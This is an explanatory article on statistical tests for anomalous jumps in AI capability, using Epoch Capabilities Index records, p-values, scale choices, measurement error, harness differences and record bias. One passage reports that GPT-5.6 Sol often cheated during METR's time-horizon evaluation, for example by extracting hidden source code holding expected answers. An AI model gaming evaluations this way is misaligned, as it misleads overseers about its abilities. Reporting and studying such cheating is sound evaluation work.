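# Statistical tests for whether a jump in AI capability progress is anomalous

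## What it means for a jump to be anomalous

A jump in AI capability is statistically anomalous when it is larger than past progress gives reason to expect. Testing for this requires a history of scores and a rule for deciding when a new score is too high to be consistent with that history. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, used to compare models. The frontier is the best score any model has achieved by a given date. A record is a model that raises the frontier on its release, and a step is the difference in score between a record and the previous one.

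Two reasonable tests can give very different results for the same step. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Between March 2023 and June 2024, the highest score on this index rose from 125.8 to 130.0 in four steps of 0.7 to 1.2 points. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length in intermediate text before they answer. The highest score rose 6.6 points that day, to 136.6. One standard test puts the probability of a step that large under ordinary progress at about 1 in 10,000, while another, run on the same five steps, puts it at 1 in 5.

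Both figures are calculated correctly. The tiny probability depends on assuming that ordinary steps follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The large one requires no assumption about the distribution's shape, but with only four earlier steps, it is the smallest probability such a test can return. Later sections work through both calculations.

### Three questions inside "a big jump"

Someone who calls a new score a big jump may be claiming that the difference is real, that the step is larger than ordinary steps, or that progress has permanently sped up. These claims need different evidence, because a real difference may be no larger than usual, and the pace can change without any single step being unusually large.

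Whether the difference is real depends on measurement error, because ECI scores are estimates. Epoch AI gives an uncertainty interval of 127.3 to 137.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the Anthropic model that held the record before September 2024, and 133.7 to 141.2 for o1-mini. The overlap between these intervals does not show that the models are equal, but the true gap could be much smaller than 6.6 points, or larger.

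If the difference is real, whether it is unusually large depends on the baseline, meaning the earlier steps used to represent ordinary progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) defines a discontinuity as an advance well above what past progress would predict, and measures its size by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. A 2007 jump in computer chess comes to a bit over five years on that scale, and jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare across technologies. The September 2024 step of 6.6 points is small by comparison. It would have taken about two years at the pace of the preceding fifteen months, or about ten months at the roughly 8 points a year that Epoch AI estimates for the period before April 2024, using data back to December 2021. Epoch advises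 caution with scores from before 2023.

The size of a step does not by itself determine how improbable it is. Two years of progress in one release is modest compared with the chess case, but it can be a 1-in-10,000 event against a baseline of four nearly identical steps.

The remaining claim concerns a slope change, which is a lasting change in the rate of progress rather than a single large step. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found evidence of both around the reasoning models. On three of four capability measures, separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models described the data best, with reasoning models making a one-off jump and then improving two to three times as fast as the others. A different Epoch AI analysis dates the change of pace on the ECI to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. If that date is right, the pace changed before the jump.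 But break dates are hard to pin down, and Epoch claims only that the acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

### A single step and a change of slope

An invented series makes the difference concrete. A record arrives every three months and each adds 2 points, so the frontier stands at 100, 102, 104, 106 and 108 in months 0 to 12. In month 15 a model scores 114, a step of 6. At least three histories could lie behind that score. The frontier in each would run as follows:

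| Month | One-off step, then the old pace | Pace triples for good | Later progress arrives early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 15 | 114 | 114 | 114 |
| 18 | 116 | 120 | 114 |
| 21 | 118 | 126 | 114 |
| 24 | 120 | 132 | 116 |

The columns are identical up to month 15, so no test of these six scores can favour one history over another. A test can only reject a continuation of the old pace, which would have given 110. The first evidence on whether the pace has changed comes at month 18, when a one-off step and a faster pace differ by only 4 points. An error of 2 or 3 points in each score would obscure that difference. By month 24 it has grown to 12 points. If the jump was later progress arriving early, the frontier stalls until the old trend line catches up, and by month 24 the score is what it would have been without the jump.

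Forecasters faced this problem in 2026 with Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd estimated that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, but called it "just a single data point". The jump might be a fluke, or Anthropic might be catching up after a lag. Anthropic might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, which would bring future gains forward at a rate the company could not sustain. Mythos's price was about five times higher, which suggested a model about five times as large. In these cases, the old pace should return. If the models had instead learned general skills for long tasks, or AI had made Anthropic's researchers much faster, the new pace should last. Todd thought the fluke and the extra compute were the most plausible explanations, and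 listed the next one or two big releases among the things to watch.

Later models shifted the argument. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of Anthropic's internal data. Scores on Anthropic's index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger thezvi argued in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that develops its own successors) that the public models alone were consistent with a single step at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. That conclusion may be too strong, since it rests on a handful of extra models from one company. Still, distinguishing a single step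 from a faster pace requires data on more models, and re-analyzing Mythos alone could not have provided it.

Forecasters who extrapolate trends need the distinction because a one-off step raises a forecast by the same amount however far ahead they look, while a slope change raises it by more the further ahead they look. In the invented series, a forecaster in month 15 would predict 122 for a year later after a one-off step and 138 after a slope change. Todd puts something like AGI three to four years away if AI trends continue and one to two years away if they accelerate.

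Laboratories need to tell a one-off step from a lasting change in pace because their safety policies can depend on the rate of progress. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a post by Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, saying that this rate "determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), it includes a threshold of two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Zinner reports that Anthropic said in a share-offering filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk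 Report* (2026) had called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. A one-off step could also produce two years' worth of progress in one year. In the invented series, which normally rises 8 points a year, an extra 8 points in a single release would double one year's progress without changing the underlying pace. But the policy also requires that a continuation of the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, and a one-off step gives no reason to expect that.

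### The parts of a test

A statistical test begins with a null model, a description of ordinary progress that the analyst assumes is true until the data contradict it. A simple null model for the invented series might be that every step, including the next one, is drawn at random from the same distribution, with an average of 2 points. The p-value is the probability, under the null model, of a step at least as large as the one observed. The 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5 figures for September 2024 are both p-values, and they differ because they come from different null models.

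How surprising a step is depends on how much ordinary steps vary. Analysts usually measure this variation with the standard deviation, which is roughly the typical distance of a value from the average. To compute it, the analyst squares each step's distance from the average, adds the squares, divides by one less than the number of steps and takes the square root. Steps of 1, 2 and 3 points have an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so a new step of 4 points lies two standard deviations above the average. If the earlier steps were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 points, the average would still be 2 but the standard deviation would be 0.1, and the same new step would lie twenty standard deviations above the average.

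Some tests assume no particular distribution, only that the steps are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the same steps is equally probable. The newest of five exchangeable steps therefore has a 1 in 5 chance of being the largest. Exchangeability is a weak assumption, but it can fail. If developers start releasing models less often, each release will include more progress, so later steps will tend to be larger than earlier ones even if nothing anomalous has happened.

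To turn a p-value into a decision, the analyst chooses a false-alarm rate before looking at the new step. This is the probability that the test flags an ordinary step as anomalous, and 5% is a common choice. The threshold is the step size that ordinary steps exceed with that probability. The test is one-sided because only unusually large steps count as anomalous here. False alarms become more likely as new records arrive and the test is repeated. At a 5% rate, twenty independent tests on ordinary steps produce one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is 64%.

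A stricter false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which causes the test to miss more real anomalies. A test's power is the probability that it detects an anomaly of a given size when there is one. When power is low, a negative result is hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's comparison of trends, the one measure with no sign of acceleration came from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. Epoch had only about a year of data on that benchmark from before the reasoning models, and warned that this gave little power to detect a break. Progress on the benchmark may have been steady, or it may have sped up by too little to detect with so little data.

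A p-value is the probability that a jump at least as large as the one observed would occur if progress were ordinary. It is not the probability that progress was ordinary. For example, if a coin from a shop till is tossed seven times and lands heads every time, the p-value under the null model of a fair coin is 1 in 128. Hardly anyone would put the chance that the coin is fair at 1 in 128, because trick coins are so rare in tills.

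The 1 in 10,000 figure is evidence against the null model as a whole, including its assumption of a bell curve, which four earlier steps are far too few to establish. The figure therefore doesn't mean there is a 99.99% probability that something extraordinary happened in September 2024. Someone can accept the calculation, reject the null model, and still think the progress was ordinary, if ordinary progress occasionally includes a step of that size.

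## Choosing the series and the scale

Before computing a p-value, an analyst has to decide which scores to include in the history and what units to measure them in. Either decision can create or remove a jump. Suppose one model raises the best score on a benchmark from 50% to 60%, and a later model raises it from 90% to 95%. The earlier gain is twice as large in percentage points, but the later model cut the error rate by half, and the earlier one cut it by only a fifth.

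Log-odds give more weight than percentages do to gains near the top of the scale. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a score of 90% means odds of 9 and a score of 95% means odds of 19. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The gain from 50% to 60% is 0.41 in log-odds, while the gain from 90% to 95% is 0.75, even though it is half as large in percentage points.

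### What equal distances mean

Two steps are equal in raw percentages when they add the same number of solved tasks, and equal in log-odds when they multiply the odds of success by the same factor. If Epoch's formula is right, equal steps on the ECI produce equal changes in log-odds on any given benchmark.

Time horizons also require a choice of scale. METR records how long tasks take skilled humans and reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It put this time horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, the update added 426, more than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, the update added 1.3 doublings, compared with about 14 between one second and 293 minutes. The logarithmic scale is closer to how most people would describe the update, but that intuition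 doesn't prove that capability grows with the logarithm of task length.

### The formula behind the ECI

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, meaning that the best models all end up near the maximum score. A long history therefore has to combine different tests, and many pairs of models have never taken the same ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the formula that Epoch uses to combine them. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is:

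score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when its input is zero. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Item response theory, a method from psychology, uses formulas of this kind to compare people who answered different questions.

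On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1 per ECI point, models with ECI scores of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Each 10-point step in ECI adds exactly 1 to the log-odds, but the gain in benchmark score shrinks from 23 percentage points to 7.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, choosing values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it gives a model a score.

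The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling all of them and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The choice does not affect a test for anomalies, because a different one would multiply every step by the same factor.

The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on an important assumption, that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false and say they adopted it for simplicity. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than the index's formula predicted. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. An outside extension of the index, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), gives each model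 separate scores for fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. A large step in only one of these could look ordinary on a single combined scale. The extra detail makes the results less stable, since four of the project's ten runs settled on a second solution that placed the human baselines slightly differently.

The single number also predicts METR's time horizon, which is not one of the benchmarks used to estimate it. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in log horizon. Individual benchmarks typically explained less, with a median of 62% among the 18 that had enough data. When the index launched, Epoch found that a gain of 5 points corresponded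 to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 is 5.0 points above Opus 4.5 in the September 2026 edition of the index, so this rule would have predicted about one doubling, and METR measured 1.3.

### The Bayesian revision

The uncertainty in these scores has been measured in different ways. The error bars in the original paper show how far one model's capability could move before the fit became 5% worse, so they don't represent probabilities. By September 2026, Epoch was using a bootstrap, which involved refitting the index to 500 randomly resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the scores varied.

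Epoch then moved to a Bayesian model, in a report of 4 November 2026 that Epoch AI's *Our latest work* credits to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it using the data. Given the model's assumptions, the true score has a 90% probability of lying inside the resulting 90% interval. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between models.

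Comparing two AI models' scores directly is more useful for studying a jump than comparing their separate intervals. Errors in the two scores can be correlated, for instance when both models took a benchmark whose difficulty Epoch has misjudged. The intervals may then overlap even though one model is almost certainly better. A Bayesian model produces many plausible sets of scores, so the analyst can count how often one AI model beats the other, or how often the gap exceeds 3 points. Neither the intervals nor the direct comparison accounts for the possibility that the S-curve or the single number is the wrong description.

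### Ceilings

On the invented benchmark above, a model at 180 on the index would score 98% and one at 190 would score 99%, so an advance half as large as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 would raise the score by only one percentage point. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key make this worse by holding even a perfect model below 100%. Differences are also hard to see at the bottom, where all models score close to zero, or close to 25% when guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions.

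Log-odds stretch the top of the scale, which brings the opposite risk: one lucky answer could look like a leap. On a test with 100 questions, going from 50 correct answers to 51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while going from 98 to 99 adds 0.70. A perfect score has infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with a lower score. Choosing 99% gives 4.6 and choosing 99.9% gives 6.9, a difference as large as the step from 50% to 91%.

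An index built from many benchmarks reduces the problem, because harder tests can separate models that have saturated the easier ones. But Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the revised index still depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores. The newest benchmarks are also a problem, because few models do well on them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

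### Do the intervals mean anything?

Some critics doubt that any of these scales can measure the size of a jump. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that most benchmarks are mixed collections of tasks that their designers choose and weight, often subjectively. Such scores can roughly rank models or show when a model reaches a milestone, but they can't show that one gain was bigger than another unless they are proportional to what people want to measure. For example, a sudden gain of 20 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems, means the model solved 60 more problems. The model might have become much better at mathematics, or it might have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems required.

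Lizka is more comfortable with quantities that have natural units, such as time horizons and the profits an AI agent earns. In this view, combining benchmarks doesn't necessarily help, because their distortions may not cancel out. Twenty benchmarks with the same trend might amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

Natural units don't settle the question either, as the choice between minutes and doublings shows. On the ECI, the distances between models depend partly on the assumed S-curve. The gain from 90% to 95% is 1.8 times as large as the gain from 50% to 60% with the logistic curve, and 1.4 times as large with the curve of the normal distribution. With the complementary log-log curve, a standard alternative that approaches 100% more quickly, the gain from 50% to 60% is slightly larger. If an analyst assumes only that better models score higher, without choosing a curve,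 the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them. Similarly, nobody can say whether the difference between IQs of 85 and 100 is as large as the difference between 130 and 145.

The mix of benchmarks can distort distances on the scale too. Researchers design new tests to distinguish between the models available at the time. If newer tests focus on mathematics and coding, where reasoning models are especially strong, part of the September 2024 jump would come from the choice of tests.

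Epoch says the ECI scale is linear, so that in theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on it, though other things people care about needn't be linear in ECI points. This is a reasonable reading if the index's formula holds, but critics dispute the formula. The index's close relationship with METR's time horizons offers some support, but less than it appears to, because METR also fits a logistic curve to models' successes and failures and so makes a similar assumption.

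A better reply, at least for September 2024, uses only the order of the models. After o1-mini reached 136.6, the next four models to set records among non-reasoning models scored 132.7, 134.3, 135.2 and 135.8 in the September 2026 edition. GPT-4.5 was the first non-reasoning model to pass o1-mini, more than five months after o1-mini's release. This is evidence that o1-mini was well ahead of its time, and stretching or compressing the ECI scale can't change the order. Errors in the scores could change it, though, and the number of models in between depends on how often companies release them.

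This reply doesn't justify every comparison of steps. A distribution-free test ranks steps by size, and a change of scale can reorder them, as it did with the two gains at the start of this section. Comparisons between neighbouring steps are the safest, because a smooth distortion changes little over a short stretch of the scale. An analyst who finds an anomaly in ECI points can repeat the test in log horizon, and should be suspicious of a result that appears on only one scale.

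### The running series

The worked examples in later sections use record ECI scores from March 2023 to April 2026. The scores come from a table of record holders that Epoch published with an analysis of GPT-4's unusually long lead. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the analysis in July. Where a company released several models on one day, the series includes only the best.

| Release date | Record holder | ECI | Step | Days since previous record |
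|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | – | – |
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.9 | 1.1 | 352 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 0.7 | 40 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 1.2 | 34 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 1.2 | 38 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 6.6 | 84 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 6.1 | 96 |
| 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.9 | 2.2 | 104 |
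| 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 2.2 | 16 |
| 10 June 2025 | o3-pro | 148.0 | 0.9 | 55 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 2.0 | 58 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | 0.5 | 61 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 2.9 | 42 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.7 | 1.3 | 23 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 1.2 | 56 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.9 | 2.0 | 28 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 3.4 | 49 |

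The 16 steps add up to 35.5 points, with a mean of 2.22 and a standard deviation of 1.80. The two steps from late 2024 account for more than a third of the total. Without them, the mean is 1.63 and the standard deviation is 0.85.

### Other ways to build it

The choice of starting point can create an artificial jump. Epoch AI treats GPT-4 as the first frontier model in the standard dataset, which leaves out models from before 2023. The best earlier entry is Meta's LLaMA-65B, which was released 18 days before GPT-4 and scores 109.7 in the September 2026 edition. A series starting with LLaMA-65B would open with a step of more than 16 points, by far the largest in the series, only because the dataset lacks the stronger models that came before it.

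Counting same-day releases separately would have a subtler effect. It would make ordinary steps look smaller and the next jump more surprising, although progress had been the same. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro together, and counting them separately in the September edition would split one step of 3.2 points into steps of 0.1 and 3.0. Splitting the steps for four other pairs of OpenAI models as well would raise the number of steps from 16 to 21 and lower the mean from 2.2 points to 1.7. An earlier edition of the index even scored different settings of the same model separately, such as GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort, so one release could set several records.

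Analysts who look only at named generations go to the other extreme. The index rises 24.2 points in one step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, because their series leaves out the nine record-setting releases in between, along with any information about how the gain arrived. Another option is a series for one company, such as Anthropic's version of the index, covered later. For OpenAI alone, the September 2024 step would be 7.6 points in the September edition, one point more than for the industry as a whole.

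The time between records ranges from 16 days to almost a year. Dividing each step by the gap before it gives a rate, but that rate is fragile when the gap is short. o3 has the highest rate because it gained 2.2 points in 16 days, or 50 points a year, compared with 29 for o1-mini. If Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous record, had come out a week earlier, o3's rate would fall to 35. Longer gaps don't reliably bring larger steps either. The correlation between gap and step is almost exactly zero across all 16 steps. Leaving out the year after GPT-4 raises it to 0.54, so whether waiting time seems to matter depends on that one unusual gap.

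Taking the best score on each day gives an evenly spaced series, but that score did not change on 1,120 of the 1,136 days after GPT-4's release. Calendar quarters are more practical. From the second quarter of 2023, the frontier rose by 0, 0, 0, 1.1 and 3.1 points, and then by 6.6 in the third quarter of 2024. That last rise is about 4 standard deviations above the average of the previous five. In the series of records, the same 6.6-point rise is 23 standard deviations above the average of the four earlier steps. Quarterly totals combine the three records of spring 2024 into one rise and include the quarters with no rise, so ordinary progress looks much more variable.

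Later sections use records because each step then corresponds to a particular release, and people who ask whether a model was a jump usually have a particular release in mind. However, the series leaves out the waiting times between records and every model that didn't set one.

### Later editions of the index

Epoch estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can shift the scores of others. In the September 2026 edition, GPT-4 has 126.2 points instead of 125.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.7 instead of 161.3. The total rise and the mean step are unchanged, and the standard deviation is 1.83 instead of 1.80.

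Individual steps changed more. The step to Claude 3 Opus fell from 1.1 points to 0.3, and the step to GPT-5.2 Pro grew from 1.3 to 2.0. The Claude 3 Opus revision greatly affects the result for September 2024, because that step is one of only four in the baseline. The standard deviation of the four rises from 0.24 to 0.42, and o1-mini's step falls from 23 standard deviations above their average to 13, even though Epoch barely changed o1-mini's own score.

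The examples use only the earlier edition, because combining editions can create differences that exist in neither. The September edition adds one more record, Claude Fable 5 (9 June 2026), at 162.5 points, which is 0.8 above GPT-5.5 Pro in that edition. Measured against GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.3 in the earlier edition, the step would appear to be 1.2 points, or 50% larger.

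## Ruling out measurement error

Before testing whether a step is unusually large, an analyst should check that the two models differ at all. A benchmark score always contains some luck, because its designers could have chosen other questions and the model could have answered the same questions differently. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the estimate's error. For a score p on n unrelated questions, each marked right or wrong:

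standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose an old model scores 70% on a benchmark with 500 questions and a new model scores 76%. The standard errors are 2.0 and 1.9 percentage points. If the models had answered separate sets of questions, their errors would be independent, and the 6-point difference would have a standard error of √(2.0² + 1.9²), or about 2.8 points. The difference would then be about 2.1 standard errors from zero (z ≈ 2.1). Two equally good models would produce a z that high about once in 60 comparisons.

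### The paired test

Usually both models answer the same questions. An easy set of questions then raises both scores, and much of the luck cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. To take advantage of this, the analyst needs to know which questions each model solved:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 330 | 20 |
| **Old model wrong** | 50 | 100 |

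McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 70 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The new model won 50 and lost 20:

z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) ≈ 3.6

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend an exact version that computes the coin-toss probability directly. The chance of at least 50 heads in 70 tosses is about 1 in 4,500, which is much stronger evidence than before from the same two scores.

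Pairing helps more when the models' results on individual questions are more strongly correlated. In the example, the correlation is 0.65. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular benchmarks. At a correlation of 0.3, the same two scores would give a z of only 2.6.

Outsiders often see only the total scores, so they can't run McNemar's test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. Here that would be roughly 2 points, which gives a z of about 3.

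### Related questions and repeated runs

These formulas assume that the questions are unrelated. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several of them wrong. When Miller treated each passage as a cluster, the standard error was three times as large as the one from the simple formula. If the 500 questions in the example came in 100 groups of five, and the difference between the models was identical within each group, they would contain only as much information as 100 unrelated questions, and the z of 3.6 would fall to 1.6.

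Published standard errors may often be too small. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. Correcting an error of that size would reduce a z-score of 3.6 to between 1.4 and 2.2.

Scores also vary between runs of the same model on the same test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve combinations of model, software and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always output its most probable next word, did not remove the variation. Small numerical differences in the computation can change one word, and the attempts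 then diverge.

Averaging several runs reduces the effect of this kind of luck, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the difference gets smaller. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a power analysis in which detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

Repeated runs don't measure how much a score depends on the choice of questions. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports five runs of Astra, an OpenAI model, on 50 computer-use tasks. The average score was 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, and 48 of the tasks got the same score in every run. A different set of 50 tasks could have changed the result much more. Astra fully solved 87% of the tasks on average, and the simple formula gives that figure a standard error of almost 5 points.

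Miller separates the two sources of luck by splitting the variance, which is the square of the standard error:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between answers / K) / n

Here K is the number of times the model answers each question. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. More runs can't reduce it to zero. An analyst with one run per question shouldn't add a separate allowance for run-to-run variation, because the question-level results already include it.

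### Errors that more questions do not cure

A large sample makes a measurement precise, but the test may not measure what the analyst intends. Many modern benchmarks test a model together with a harness, the software that presents the tasks, provides tools and manages the model's memory. Changing the harness can produce a jump in scores without any change in the model.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received very different scores on the same day under two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The gap doesn't come from how long the model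 reasoned, since at maximum effort the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and the like-for-like gain was 55 points rather than 92. That is still a very large gain, so the change of harness explains only part of the jump.

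Sol had shown the same sensitivity in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI argues that these settings are closer to real use. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. Either setup can be reasonable, as long as the new model and the baseline use the same one.

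Less visible differences in how a benchmark is run can also change scores. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), Anthropic tested one model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, with different limits on computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher under the most generous limits than under the strictest. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the setups match. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. A benchmark's tasks can also change while its name stays the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has new resource limits, corrected tasks and no saturated tasks, so scores from before and after the update are not directly comparable and should not be treated as one continuous series.

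The problem is often small on simpler tests. Epoch AI ran GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, independently, and most of its scores closely matched the developers' own. One exception was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for which Anthropic claimed 65% and Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings. Combining benchmarks in an index doesn't solve this problem, and Epoch AI lists making the underlying scores comparable as future work on the ECI.

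Contamination, which happens when a model has seen test questions or answers before, is harder to detect. Agents with web access may also find the answers during the test. *Position* (Oh, 2026) cites evidence that accuracy on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, drops substantially when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning. Partial memorisation of the test would cause such a drop, but sensitivity to wording could too.

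A score gain caused by contamination can easily be statistically significant. Suppose two models take a 500-question benchmark and are identical except that the new one has memorised the answers to 30 questions that the old one fails. The new model scores 6 points higher and is right on all 30 questions where their results differ, so McNemar's test gives a z of 5.5, higher than in the example without contamination. If the same share of a larger benchmark had leaked, z would be higher still.

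Scoring rules can matter even more. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
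| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, which puts Sol slightly below the 719 minutes METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6. Counting cheating as success puts Sol about 4.5 doublings above Opus 4.6. So the same attempts show either no improvement or an extraordinary jump, depending on the scoring rule. METR considers none of the figures robust, and concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art. The interval of 5 to 40 hours does not include the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

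### Why records are biased upward

Record scores also tend to be too high, because a model is more likely to set a record when it is lucky. Suppose ten equally good models take a test, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best score will be about 3 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the models answer the same questions, because some of their error is shared. If their errors had a correlation of 0.65, the bias would be about 1.8 points.

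Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this bias for SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 models shared the lead with 79.2%. They repeatedly ranked the models on random subsets of the tasks, measured how far each subset's winner scored above its own full-benchmark result, and scaled the average excess to the full number of tasks. They estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

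Luck can even create a series of records when nothing is improving. If developers kept releasing equally good models, an occasional lucky score would raise the frontier and no unlucky score would ever lower it. Luck in the new record makes a step too large, but luck in the old record makes it too small, so an analyst who subtracts an estimated bias from the new record should correct the old one too. A cleaner solution is to test both models again on new questions, because rerunning them on the old ones removes the luck in their answers but not the luck in which questions were chosen.

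### Carrying the error into later tests

Measurement error affects the new step and the baseline steps alike:

observed step = true step + error in the new score − error in the old score

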